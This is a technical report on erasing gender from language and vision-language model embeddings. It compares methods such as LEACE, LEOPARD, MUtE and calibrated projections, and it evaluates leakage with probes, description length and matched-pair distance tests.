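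FaRM, introduced in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), trains a neural network to spread out the vectors within each gender until the two groups overlap. This makes gender harder to classify, because classifiers work better when members of the same class are close together. FaRM measures spread with the rate-distortion function, which *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (2022) defines as the minimum number of bits per vector needed to encode a set of vectors to within a given error. More widely scattered vectors take more bits. A later version, KRaM, uses kernels, which are similarity functions that can capture nonlinear patterns.

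Spreading out the men's vectors and the women's vectors does not in itself bring a man's vector closer to that of his female counterpart. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* also points out that FaRM and KRaM learn invertible functions, which only come close to losing information after training. An invertible function cannot send two different vectors to the same point, so to the extent that this description holds, pairs that start apart cannot become identical.

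LEOPARD, the eraser that *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* proposes, is an orthogonal projection, but it usually removes many more directions than LEACE. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and training looks for the projection that makes the two groups' distributions most alike. The measure is maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

average similarity between two men + average similarity between two women − 2 × average similarity between a man and a woman.

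LEOPARD uses a kernel that scores the similarity of two vectors close to 1 when they are near each other and closer to 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, the discrepancy between the distributions for men and women is zero only if the distributions are identical. The part of the discrepancy that compares the two groups pairs every man with every woman, so two inputs that differ only in gender count no more than a male surgeon and an unrelated female poet. Because the discrepancy measure does not explicitly enforce equal means, LEOPARD has an optional first stage that applies an orthogonal version of LEACE.

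LEOPARD is an orthogonal projection, so it cannot move the members of a pair further apart. It also cannot multiply gender by profession or rotate only the women's vectors, which limits what it can keep. In the example with the 80–20 split, the only projection that makes the groups' distributions identical removes both coordinates. If a pair's difference is spread evenly over all dimensions and a projection keeps half of them, the distance within the pair falls by 29%, but the distances between unrelated texts may fall just as much.

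Obliviator directly measures dependence between the vectors and gender using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares similarities between vectors with similarities between their labels. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. As *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes, each round trains a neural network and then solves an eigenvalue problem to find the directions that best satisfy a criterion. Both steps reduce dependence on gender while preserving dependence on other information. The supervised version also uses task labels, such as profession, to decide what to preserve. Training the network for too long before erasure starts can make the representations so complex that the smooth functions Obliviator uses to detect gender no longer constrain them well. Obliviator's objective rewards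 dependence on the original vectors as a group, but it doesn't reward sending a particular man and woman to the same place.

Simai and colleagues took a different approach, with a method that can either erase a concept or change it. An encoder turns each vector into a code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the vector from the code and the person's gender. The training loss is

reconstruction error + *λ* × HSIC(code, gender),

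where *λ* sets how strongly to penalise dependence. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the code can omit it and still allow an accurate reconstruction. Giving the decoder the other gender produces an estimate of the counterpart's vector. On the BERT vectors of the Bias in Bios biographies, a nonlinear probe identified gender from the codes with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male".

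Simai and colleagues also proved that this approach gives both members of a pair the same code under certain conditions. Each vector must be determined by gender and some remaining content, gender and content must be independent, and reconstruction and erasure must both be perfect. In addition, any rearrangement of the content's possible values must change their probabilities.

The product *g* × *t* shows why the last condition matters. When half of each gender are doctors, swapping doctors and nurses leaves the probabilities unchanged. The product is then independent of gender, and multiplying it by *g* recovers *t* perfectly, but the two members of every pair have opposite codes. If 60% of each gender were doctors, a code that was independent of gender and allowed perfect reconstruction would have to be the same for male and female doctors, and likewise for nurses, so the two members of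 each pair would have the same code.

The condition is hard for real text to meet, though Simai and colleagues describe it as mild. If every biography in a dataset appears once, all have the same probability, and rearranging them leaves the distribution unchanged. Continuous distributions also always have such rearrangements.

Training may still find the right pairing without this guarantee. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues generated vectors from three content coordinates and a concept with four values, then compared each converted vector with its true counterpart. The content followed a bell curve in every direction, which has infinitely many symmetries, but the mean squared error was only 0.011, compared with 1.530 when the vectors were left unchanged. The error rose to 0.056 when the concept depended moderately on one of the content coordinates, and to 0.206 when that coordinate determined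 the concept completely. The simulation made the right pairing unusually easy to find, because three of each vector's sixteen coordinates copied the content and were already identical within every pair.

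## Can an eraser be built to make matched pairs coincide?

An eraser can make matched pairs coincide exactly if someone lists them in advance. A projection fitted on pairs can also bring similar new pairs much closer together than LEACE brought pairs in BERT. This is less certain to work for pairs that differ in other ways.

### Neutralising and equalising

The oldest of these methods edits the vectors of single words. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) started with ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The differences were not parallel, because some words have other uses ("man the station"), each pair has its own stereotypes, and word counts from finite text are noisy. One direction still accounted for most of the variation, and the researchers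 took it as the gender direction, *u*.

They then treated words in two ways. Neutralising is for words that should have no gender, such as "nurse" or "babysit". It removes the component along *u* and rescales the result to length one:

*w* → (*w* − (*w*·*u*)*u*) / ‖*w* − (*w*·*u*)*u*‖.

Equalising is for listed pairs, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It takes the average of the two vectors and removes the average's component along *u*, which leaves a vector *ν*. The two words then become

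*ν* + √(1 − ‖*ν*‖²) *u* and *ν* − √(1 − ‖*ν*‖²) *u*.

The two members of the pair now differ only along *u*, and neutralised words have no component along *u*. Every neutralised word is therefore equally far from both members, so "babysit" is no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather".

Equalising does not bring the pair together. For example, if the first of three coordinates is gender, equalising moves two words from (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8) to about (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4). They are 1.65 apart both before and after, but the whole difference now lies along the gender axis. If their original gender coordinates had not been equal and opposite, the distance would have grown. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept the words apart on purpose, so that "father" would still be to "male" as "mother" is to "female".

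If we now project out the gender axis, both words land on (0, 0.4, 0.4). Projection without equalising would have left them 1.13 apart. The two steps together make any listed pair coincide, but they also remove useful distinctions. For example, unlike "grandmother", "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". The method also needs a list of pairs, which we can compile for a dictionary but not for every sentence someone might write.

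### A projection calibrated on paired prompts

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, replaced the list with a single matrix that applies to any text. They worked with vision-language models such as CLIP, which represent images and captions in the same space. They start with an orthogonal projection, *P*₀, that removes the directions of prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female".

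This projection can backfire. When one version of CLIP classified hair colour in celebrity photographs, *P*₀ lowered its accuracy for the worst-served combination of hair colour and gender from 75.9% to 61.4%. Chuang and colleagues therefore calibrated the projection on *n* pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If *z*ᵢ and *z*′ᵢ are the embeddings of pair *i*, they choose the matrix *P* that minimises

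‖*P* − *P*₀‖² + (*λ*/*n*) × the sum over all pairs of ‖*Pz*ᵢ − *Pz*′ᵢ‖².

The first term keeps *P* close to the original projection. The second penalises the distance that remains within each pair, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

*P* = *P*₀(*I* + *λD*)⁻¹,

where *D* is the average over the pairs of (*z*ᵢ − *z*′ᵢ)(*z*ᵢ − *z*′ᵢ)ᵀ. This matrix records how far the pair differences extend in each direction. With calibration, accuracy for the worst-served group rose to 82.2%.

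Without *P*₀, the formula divides a vector's component along each principal direction of *D* by 1 + *λs*², where *s*² is the mean square of the pair differences along that direction. Because the differences are squared, opposite ones don't cancel as they do in an average. For the earlier pairs with differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4), projection only reduced the distance within each pair from 5 to 4. With *λ* = 1, the calibration matrix divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 17, reducing the distance to 0.38.

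The eraser also shrinks all other differences in those directions. In this two-dimensional example, it brings any two vectors at least ten times closer, whether or not they form a pair, so a small distance within pairs means little by itself.

Chuang and colleagues measured how well calibration works on new pairs. They fitted the matrix, without *P*₀, on prompts about 80 professions and tested it on 20 others. The average distances within pairs were as follows.

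| Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, professions used for fitting | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Gender, new professions | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Race, professions used for fitting | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Race, new professions | 0.69 | 0.26 |

For gender, the distance fell by 75%, from 0.56 to 0.14, for the professions used for fitting and by 70% for new ones. LEACE never reduced the distance by more than 10% in Billa's results for BERT, though those pairs concerned other concepts. The researchers set *λ* to 500, so if every pair had differed by the same vector of length 0.56, the formula would have cut the distance to less than 0.004. The pair differences must therefore have been spread over many directions, and in some directions they were too small for the penalty to remove.

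Bringing the prompts together had a smaller effect on the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a firefighter". For new professions, the gender imbalance in the pictures fell from 0.412 to 0.354, on a scale where 0 is an even split between men and women and 0.71 means only one gender appears.

The same matrix also gives a weaker version of the guarantee from equalising. Chuang and colleagues proved that applying (*I* + *λD*)⁻¹ is the best way to make a neutral prompt about equally similar to both members of each pair while moving it as little as possible.

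### Later projections

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that projections like *P*₀ remove too much. The embeddings of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" both encode the profession, so removing both directions removes it along with gender. Their method removes only the difference between the two embeddings. For each prompt, GPT-5 writes a male and a female version in several phrasings. The method averages the embeddings of each version, rescales both averages to length one, and subtracts one from the other to get that prompt's gender direction.

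Removing this direction completely would make the two averages coincide. Lian and colleagues remove only part of it, to keep the edited vector closer to the original.

In *BioPro*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) take their pairs from an image generator that can redraw a person with a different gender and leave the rest of the picture much the same. They use 5,000 pictures of each gender, compute the pair differences inside a captioning model, and find the main directions of those differences. They then project out these directions, but only for pictures that leave the person's gender unclear. If a picture plainly shows a woman, they leave its vector unchanged so that the caption can still say she is a woman. Most of the matched pairs used to fit the projection would therefore still have different vectors.

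### MUtE

MUtE, the nonlinear eraser that Saillenfest introduced in September 2026, is designed to make men's and women's vectors coincide. Making the vectors independent of gender doesn't determine which man's vector should share a point with which woman's, so MUtE computes a counterpart for every input.

1. Train a classifier to predict gender from the vector.
2. Rotate all the vectors in the same way.
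3. Reshape each coordinate into a standard bell curve, separately for men and women. A man whose value is higher than 84% of the men's gets a new value of about 1, and so does a woman whose value is higher than 84% of the women's.
4. Repeat the rotation and reshaping until a probe can no longer distinguish the groups, which took 70 rounds for the Bias in Bios biographies.

The result is one map for men, *f*<sub>m</sub>, and another for women, *f*<sub>w</sub>, both leading to the same bell-shaped distribution. To erase gender from a new vector, MUtE uses the classifier to predict the gender, then applies the corresponding map.

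Both maps are invertible. MUtE can therefore send a man's vector *x* forward through the men's map and back through the women's, which gives a computed counterpart:

*x*′ = *f*<sub>w</sub>⁻¹(*f*<sub>m</sub>(*x*)).

Erasing *x*′ with the women's map gives *f*<sub>m</sub>(*x*) again, so the input and its computed counterpart land on the same point.

The pair coincides because of how MUtE defines the counterpart, even if *x*′ is nothing like the vector of the actual swapped text. MUtE matches men and women by rank within their own group, and equal rank need not mean similar content. With the earlier 80–20 split of doctors and nurses, reshaping a profession coordinate would send both the median man, a doctor, and the median woman, a nurse, to zero.

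### When the classifier picks the wrong map

MUtE's theory assumes that the classifier is never wrong. Real groups overlap, so the classifier mislabels some vectors and they go through the wrong map. For example, suppose men's values centre on 1 and women's on −1, both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier labels everything above zero as male. The men's map subtracts 1 and the women's map adds 1.

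| Woman's value | Her male counterpart's value | After MUtE | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 and −0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

In the first row, MUtE works as intended. In the second, the classifier misclassifies the woman as a man, and erasure does not bring the pair closer. MUtE also places her computed counterpart at −1.5 instead of 2.5. Saillenfest saw the same pattern in artificial data, where the computed counterparts of misclassified points lay in roughly the opposite direction from the correct ones.

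In the third row, the classifier classifies both people correctly, but MUtE pushes them apart because it corrects for the full gap of 2 between the groups, while this pair differed by only 0.2. Something similar could happen to long biographies if changing one pronoun shifts the vector by much less than the average difference between men's and women's biographies.

Saillenfest acknowledges that misrouting prevents the two distributions from matching exactly. To limit the effect of misrouting, MUtE fits its maps with the true labels and keeps every estimated density above zero. In tests, probe accuracy still dropped to about that of always guessing the majority label.

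### Turning computed counterparts back into text

Saillenfest converted computed counterparts into text to test how well they can substitute for real ones. The experiment used 628 Bias in Bios biographies of fewer than 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), short enough for an existing model that reconstructs text from embeddings. MUtE used the true gender labels here, so no biography was misrouted.

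For comparison, Saillenfest swapped the gendered words in each biography by rule, then embedded and decoded the result. The comparison also included two simpler ways of computing a counterpart. A mean shift adds the difference between the group means. Linear optimal transport also adjusts the spread of one group to match the other, while moving the vectors as little as possible. The table shows how many of the gendered words in the decoded text had the intended gender, and how much the text overlapped with the rule-swapped biography (BLEU, from 0 to 100).

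| Embedding decoded | Intended gender | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Actual swapped text | 0.98 | 78.7 |
| MUtE | 0.85 | 32.9 |
| Linear optimal transport | 0.65 | 60.5 |
| Mean shift | 0.46 | 61.0 |

According to Saillenfest, the two simpler methods have high overlap because they change too little. They mostly reproduce the original biography, which shares nearly all its words with the swapped one. MUtE changes more but, in Saillenfest's view, still preserves the core meaning. It scored 0.93 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.97 for the simpler methods.

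This explains why the simpler methods score well on overlap, but it doesn't justify the loss under MUtE. The embedding of the actual swapped text did best on both measures, so changing the gender does not require changing the rest. In one example, a man had a bachelor's degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. MUtE's version changed every pronoun correctly, but it placed Mercyhurst in South Carolina and said the doctorate came from an "Eric University" in Pennsylvania. Linear optimal transport kept both institutions nearly intact, but its version began with "He received her BA".

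The mean shift's low score suggests that the average difference between the groups is not enough to turn one member of a pair into the other, but a more flexible linear map may be enough. When Saillenfest fitted a linear regression for each gender to imitate MUtE's counterparts, 92% of the gendered words came out as intended, though text overlap was slightly lower still, at 31.2.

### Erasing and refilling

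An older approach changes only the part of the vector that a linear eraser would remove. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) used INLP to find eight directions in BERT that indicate whether a word is inside a relative clause. It then reversed the vector's components along those directions where necessary, so that BERT would process a word outside the clause as if it were inside.

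Lemberger and Saillenfest adapted this idea to attributes such as gender in 2024, with a more careful way of choosing the new value. They split each vector into a component along the gender direction, *x*<sub>∥</sub>, and the rest, *x*<sub>⊥</sub>. To compute the female counterpart of a man's text, they keep *x*<sub>⊥</sub> and replace the gender component with

*W*<sub>w</sub>*x*<sub>⊥</sub> + *b*<sub>w</sub>,

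the value that a linear regression fitted on women's texts predicts from *x*<sub>⊥</sub>. The original and its computed counterpart are therefore identical after erasure, because both become *x*<sub>⊥</sub>. If the vectors follow bell curves within each gender and *x*<sub>⊥</sub> is unaffected by gender, this counterpart is the average of the possible counterfactuals under a standard causal model.

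Some of the computed counterparts look convincing. With GloVe vectors, the word nearest to the counterpart of "bridesmaids" was "groomsmen", and for "spokesman" it was "spokeswoman". But for "feminist" it was "marxist", and for "dress" it was "jersey", even though Lemberger and Saillenfest had chosen words with an intuitive gender.

They also compared computed counterparts with genuine ones, using their template sentences about people's moods. A gender classifier gave both counterparts the same label in 93.9% of cases. A mood classifier did so in 82.7% of cases when gender and mood were unrelated in its training data, and in 71.8% when the joyful sentences in that data were mostly about women.

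With the unrelated data, swapping the gender in the text changed the mood classifier's predicted probabilities by 0.159 on average, while using the computed counterpart changed them by only 0.013. The computed counterpart differs from the original only along the gender direction, so most of the effect of the text swap probably came through *x*<sub>⊥</sub>, which erasure leaves in place. This is indirect evidence that gender pairs stay apart after linear erasure. This comparison overstates the role of gender, however, because the text swap also replaced one first name with another, such as Heidi with Hugh.

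When gender and mood were correlated, the computed counterparts instead exaggerated the effect of gender, changing the predictions by 0.280 compared with 0.225 for genuine swaps. Computed counterparts also exaggerated the effects of some attributes in restaurant reviews, compared with reviews that people had edited by hand. Changing the service from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.36 stars with the edited reviews and 2.02 with the computed counterparts. The composition effect is a likely reason, since restaurants with good service tend to have good food too.

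### Pairs unlike those used for fitting

An eraser fitted on pairs shrinks only the kinds of difference found in those pairs. In the formula from Chuang and colleagues, a direction in which the fitting pairs never differ has an *s*² of zero, so the calibration matrix leaves it unchanged. Suppose we add a third dimension to the earlier example, so that the fitting pairs differ by (3, 4, 0) and (3, −4, 0). If we then test a pair that differs by (3, 0, 4), the matrix turns this difference into (0.3, 0, 4). The distance between the two test inputs falls only from 5 to 4.01, compared with a fall from 5 to 0.38 for the fitting pairs.

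Eighty pairs of prompts can provide at most 80 directions. The 20 new professions were an easy test of transfer because the prompts used the same template and gender words. Replacing "Emily" with "Jacob" in a biography, or "husband" with "wife", may move the vector in directions that don't appear when comparing "a photo of a male doctor" with "a photo of a female doctor".

There is some evidence that such directions transfer more widely, though it concerns model behavior, not the distances within pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues found that directions learned from one type of relative clause also changed BERT's predictions in sentences with other types. *BioPro*'s directions come from generated pictures, but real photographs also had larger projections onto them when a person's gender was clear than when it was not.

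*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) directly tests transfer to new gender words in image encoders that a text prompt can steer towards part of a picture. Given four women and the prompt "the elderly man", the original encoder gave the Black woman a score of 0.763, where 0.25 would be fair. Further training with a penalty for responding differently to prompts of the other gender reduced the score to 0.312, although "the elderly man" was not among the training prompts. The same training without the penalty left it at 0.759. The correction sometimes went too far. For example, the score for an Asian man and the prompt "the girl" fell from 0.549 to 0.144. These figures come from a single training run, and the new words were close in meaning to the old ones.

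Lian and colleagues avoid much of the problem by having a language model write a new pair for every prompt. But anyone who has both versions of a text can make their embeddings coincide without an eraser, by replacing each with the average of the two. A pair-trained eraser is most useful when the counterpart is missing, but then nobody can check whether the input resembles the pairs used to fit the eraser.

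## How can the information that remains be measured?

Most published tests of an eraser measure whether a classifier can still predict gender from a single erased vector. These tests compare groups, and each can detect gender only in a form its classifier can use. Comparing the erased vectors of two inputs that differed only in gender can detect differences too small to notice in one vector. It can also show that the two vectors are still far apart even though gender can't be predicted from either one.

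### Linear probes

Researchers usually judge a linear probe by its leakage:

leakage = probe accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the more common gender.

A fully trained linear probe detects no leakage on the data used to fit LEACE. LEACE makes the group means equal, so the probe's best weights are zero and it gives every input the same label. This result can confirm that the software works, but it is not evidence about nonlinear leakage or about how alike two inputs that differed only in gender are.

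The problem can carry over to new data. A probe trained on the vectors used to fit LEACE still gives every input the same label when tested on new ones, because there was nothing for it to learn. The new texts may have unequal group means, but this probe will not detect the difference. Detecting it requires a probe trained on texts that were not used to fit the eraser.

### Nonlinear probes

The usual nonlinear probes are small neural networks and kernel classifiers. A kernel classifier compares the vector with each training example *x*ᵢ and adds up the weighted similarities:

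score(*x*) = *β*₁*κ*(*x*₁, *x*) + … + *β*ₙ*κ*(*x*ₙ, *x*).

Here *κ* is the kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian or RBF kernel, the kind that LEOPARD uses.

Nonlinear probes have recovered gender after linear erasure since researchers first tried them. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, erased gender from GloVe word vectors in two ways. INLP, which removes one direction after another, needed 10 to 15 projections before a linear classifier could no longer recover gender, while removing the difference between the group means took one. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after the single mean projection, so removing more directions did not make gender harder for the network to recover.

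In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found that even more gender information remained in GloVe vectors after linear erasure. Classifiers with polynomial, RBF and Laplace kernels recovered gender with 93% to 98% accuracy, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97%. (The paper's introduction gives over 99% for the kernel classifiers, but its detailed results show that as the accuracy before erasure.) Small networks have scored anywhere from 81.6% to 97% on similar data. The erasers and the networks both differed, and a low score can always mean that the probe was weak. For example, a classifier with a sigmoid kernel scored only 49% on the same vectors on which the network scored 97%.

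Ravfogel and colleagues also built nonlinear erasers, each trained against one kind of kernel classifier. The polynomial eraser cut the accuracy of a polynomial-kernel classifier with the same settings to 59% on average, but one with different settings still scored 98%. The neural network scored 97% whichever of the seven erasers they used. A leakage test therefore has to include kinds of classifier that the eraser was not trained against.

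### Description length

Accuracy after full training doesn't distinguish gender that a probe finds within a hundred examples from gender that it finds only after a hundred thousand. Description length does. Imagine that two people both have the vectors, and one wants to send the other the gender labels in as few bits as possible. They divide the labels into batches. After each batch, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch. The total is

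cost of the first batch + sum over later labels of −log₂ *q*(label | vector),

where *q* is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label. A label costs 0.15 bits if that probability is 0.9, 1 bit if it is 0.5, and 3.3 bits if it is 0.1. When gender is easy to learn, the probe soon becomes accurate and the total is small, so a longer description means better erasure. The total also grows with the number of labels, so it is only comparable within one dataset. Like accuracy, it misses whatever the chosen probe can't use.

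*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports both measures for three nonlinear erasers. Guessing would give 50.0% accuracy on the word vectors and 53.5% on the Bias in Bios biographies. Description lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Eraser | Words: accuracy | Words: description length | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.1 | 99.4% | 2.7 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 25.3 | 58.8% | 236.9 |
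| KRaM | 53.7% | 27.9 | 56.4% | 211.8 |
| LEOPARD, after linear erasure | 51.8% | 30.4 | 54.1% | 193.5 |

On the word vectors, LEOPARD does best by both measures. On the biographies, the measures rank the erasers in opposite orders. FaRM has the longest description but the most accurate probe, while LEOPARD has the shortest description and the least accurate probe. A probe may need many examples to extract the gender information that FaRM leaves, but with enough examples it may extract more than it can after LEOPARD. If so, FaRM might be the better choice against an attacker with few labelled examples, and LEOPARD against one with many.

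### Predictive information

A leakage figure means little without the kind of classifier that produced it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a measure that makes this explicit. They take it from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, who call it V-information, where V is a class of classifiers such as all linear ones. For vectors *X* and gender *Z*, it is

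*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Z*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Z*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Z* | *X*).

The first term is the lowest average loss per label, in bits, that a classifier in V can achieve without using the vector. The second is the lowest average loss with the vector. If men and women are equally common, the first term is 1 bit. If the best classifier in V always gives the correct gender a probability of 0.9, the second is 0.15 bits, so the predictive information is 0.85 bits.

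V-information measures how much the vectors help classifiers in a class V predict gender. If V contains every possible classifier, V-information equals ordinary mutual information, which is zero only when the vectors are independent of gender. If V contains only linear classifiers, V-information is zero whenever the group means are equal. In practice, researchers train a probe from V and measure its loss on new data. Training may not find the best classifier in V, so the estimate tends to be too low.

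Accuracy and code length can give different impressions of how much information remains. Suppose a classifier always gives the correct gender a probability of 0.51. Its accuracy is 100%, but encoding each label using its predictions takes 0.97 bits, so it appears to have found only 0.03 bits of information. Scaling up a linear classifier's weights would make it more confident and shorten the code, so full training would not stop there. But a probe trained with a heavy penalty on large weights might, which is a good reason to report both accuracy and code length.

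### Combining several linear outputs

Processing a vector cannot increase its mutual information with gender, but it can increase the predictive information by turning gender into a form that a classifier in V can use. This matters when the next step is a linear classifier with several outputs, such as one for each profession.

Suppose that after erasure, men's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), women's are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and all four are equally common. Both group means are (0, 0), so the vectors are linearly guarded. Now suppose a classifier computes a score for each of four outputs and chooses the highest.

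| Output | Score | Vector for which it is highest | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *x* + *y* | (1, 1) | Man |
| B | −*x* + *y* | (−1, 1) | Woman |
| C | −*x* − *y* | (−1, −1) | Man |
| D | *x* − *y* | (1, −1) | Woman |

Each score is linear and has the same average among men and women. But choosing the highest score is not a linear operation, and someone who knows only which output scored highest can identify the gender every time.

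Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the same construction works whenever flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one gender. They also tested it on BERT vectors of the Bias in Bios biographies, after removing gender with a projection trained against a linear classifier. They jointly trained a classifier with several outputs and a second classifier that predicted gender from the first one's highest-scoring output. With four to eight outputs, the two classifiers together recovered gender perfectly.

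This is a worst case, because the outputs were trained to reveal gender, not to predict professions. An ordinary profession classifier for these biographies has 28 outputs, which is more than enough to reveal gender, but its training doesn't reward using them for that. The combination also amounts to a neural network with four to eight hidden units, so even a nonlinear probe this small can recover gender after linear erasure.

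If linear classifiers can barely predict gender from a representation, any linear yes-or-no classifier that uses it must answer yes at similar rates for men and women. Suppose men and women are equally common and no linear classifier, whatever its threshold, predicts gender with more than 51% accuracy. The two rates must then be within two percentage points of each other. Equal group means alone don't guarantee this, because a linear classifier can sometimes predict gender better than chance even when the means are equal.

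### Clusters and neighbours

Some tests look for gender in the arrangement of the vectors without training a classifier to predict it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two early ways of removing gender from word vectors. One was to use the neutralising method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The other was to train GloVe to confine gender to the last coordinate, which users could then drop.

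They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, judged by the original vectors' components along "he" minus "she". They excluded words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, so the labels reflect stereotypes. "Burly" and "rookie" count as male, for example, and "petite" and "sassy" as female. They then divided the words into two clusters with k-means, which chooses centres *c*₁ and *c*₂ to minimise

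the sum over all words of min(‖*x* − *c*₁‖², ‖*x* − *c*₂‖²).

K-means clustering doesn't use the gender labels, yet its clusters matched them for 92.5% of words after neutralising (99.9% for the ordinary vectors) and 85.6% after the GloVe method (100% for the ordinary vectors). A kernel classifier trained on 1,000 biased words identified the gender of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy after neutralising and 96.53% after the GloVe method.

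The boundary between two k-means clusters is flat and halfway between their centres, so a clustering that matches gender 92.5% of the time is also a linear classifier with 92.5% accuracy. The neutralised vectors were therefore not linearly guarded. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a direction found from ten word pairs, rather than the difference between the means of the two gender groups. LEACE fitted on these gender labels would remove that difference, so clustering is less suited to detecting the information that LEACE leaves.

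Each word's nearest neighbours show more of the gender information that remains. After neutralising, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of a word's neighbours had originally been male-biased. This count correlated with the word's own original bias at 0.686 after neutralising, compared with 0.741 before. In a similar test by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, the correlation was still 0.734 after INLP and 0.745 after a single mean projection, even though linear classifiers could no longer detect gender after either method. But nurses and receptionists also have work in common, so their vectors could be close for reasons other than gender.

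Association tests compare sets of words. One measures how much closer male names are than female names to scientific terms, relative to artistic ones. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, this effect size fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every eraser, including the linear one. A neural network could still recover gender with 97% accuracy, so a much weaker association doesn't mean gender has become hard to recover.

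### Leakage from current language models

*MANCE* provides the broadest recent figures, from tests of erasers on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using 12,000 Bias in Bios biographies. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.9% of the time. After LEACE, a small neural network predicted gender with an average accuracy of 74.3%. Also removing the two directions in which men's and women's variances differed most lowered this to 68.7%. The full method, MANCE++, then repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and shifts the vectors slightly to weaken its predictions, which lowered the average to 53.9%, the same as guessing.

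After LEACE, the probe's accuracy varies widely between models, from 53.9% for Gemma-3-12B to 88.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. The probe must have missed some information about gender in Gemma, even though the result looks like perfect erasure. Its accuracy rose to 60.6% after the two extra directions were removed, and that step can't add information about gender because it only projects the vectors LEACE has already produced.

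The probe was also fairly weak, trained for at most 200 steps on 7,200 biographies, so a stronger probe would probably score above 74.3%.

The MANCE++ result was also selected on the test data, which makes erasure look better than it is. The method edits the vectors in up to 60 rounds. Among the rounds where profession accuracy had fallen by no more than a set amount, the researchers reported the one whose test accuracy on gender was closest to guessing. With 2,400 test biographies, chance alone moves accuracy by about one percentage point, so the best of many rounds may be partly luck. Choosing the round on separate data would avoid this bias.

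### Tests on matched pairs

A probe that fails on single vectors leaves open how far apart the members of a pair are. Relative shrinkage measures how much closer erasure brings them, but an eraser that divides every vector by ten would score 90% without making any pair more alike than the texts around it. Comparing the distance with the nearest unrelated input solves this. If *a* and *b* are the erased vectors of a pair, the distance ratio is

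‖*a* − *b*‖ / (distance from *a* to the nearest input outside the pair).

If *a* is 4 away from its partner and 5 away from the nearest unrelated input, the ratio of these distances is 0.8. Dividing every vector by ten does not change the ratio. A ratio of 0 means that *a* and its partner have identical representations. The ratio depends on the number of unrelated inputs, because a larger collection is more likely to contain one close to *a*, so the same collection must be used before and after erasure. The collection should also include texts about both genders. If every unrelated input had the other gender, each would differ from *a* in gender just as the partner does, which would make the partner easier to find.

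Partner retrieval is the share of inputs whose nearest neighbour is their partner, which is also the share with a ratio below 1. This is the same as Recall@1, which Fan and colleagues used in matching court summaries across languages. Retrieval is easy to interpret but coarse. If two long biographies differ in one pronoun, each may already be the other's nearest neighbour before erasure, so erasure can't raise their score. A perfect score also doesn't show that gender is gone, because an input can still differ from its partner in a way that reveals gender.

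To detect such a difference, we can give a classifier both members of a pair in random order and have it identify the "she" version. This order test is more sensitive than an ordinary probe because whatever the two texts share cancels out. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across texts, and gender moves it up by 0.1 for "he" and down by 0.1 for "she". A probe that uses this coordinate from a single text can be right at most about 54% of the time. The order test is right every time, because the coordinate is always 0.2 higher in the "he" version than in its "she" counterpart.

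The simplest version subtracts one vector from the other and applies a linear classifier to the result. Like the ordinary linear probe, it must fail if LEACE was fitted on the same pairs, because the differences then average to zero and the best weights under logistic loss are also zero. A nonlinear classifier given both vectors can do better. In the invented example near the start of this report, projection left the man north of the woman among surgeons but south of her among nurses. The classifier can use a pair's midpoint to tell whether the pair is about surgeons or nurses, and then use which vector is farther north to identify the man.

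The members of a pair can differ even when the order test detects no difference. With the eraser that keeps only the product of gender and profession, if half of each gender are doctors, no classifier can tell which member of a pair is which, yet the two are always 2 apart. The distance ratio detects this gap because it measures any difference between the members, including one that doesn't reveal which is which.

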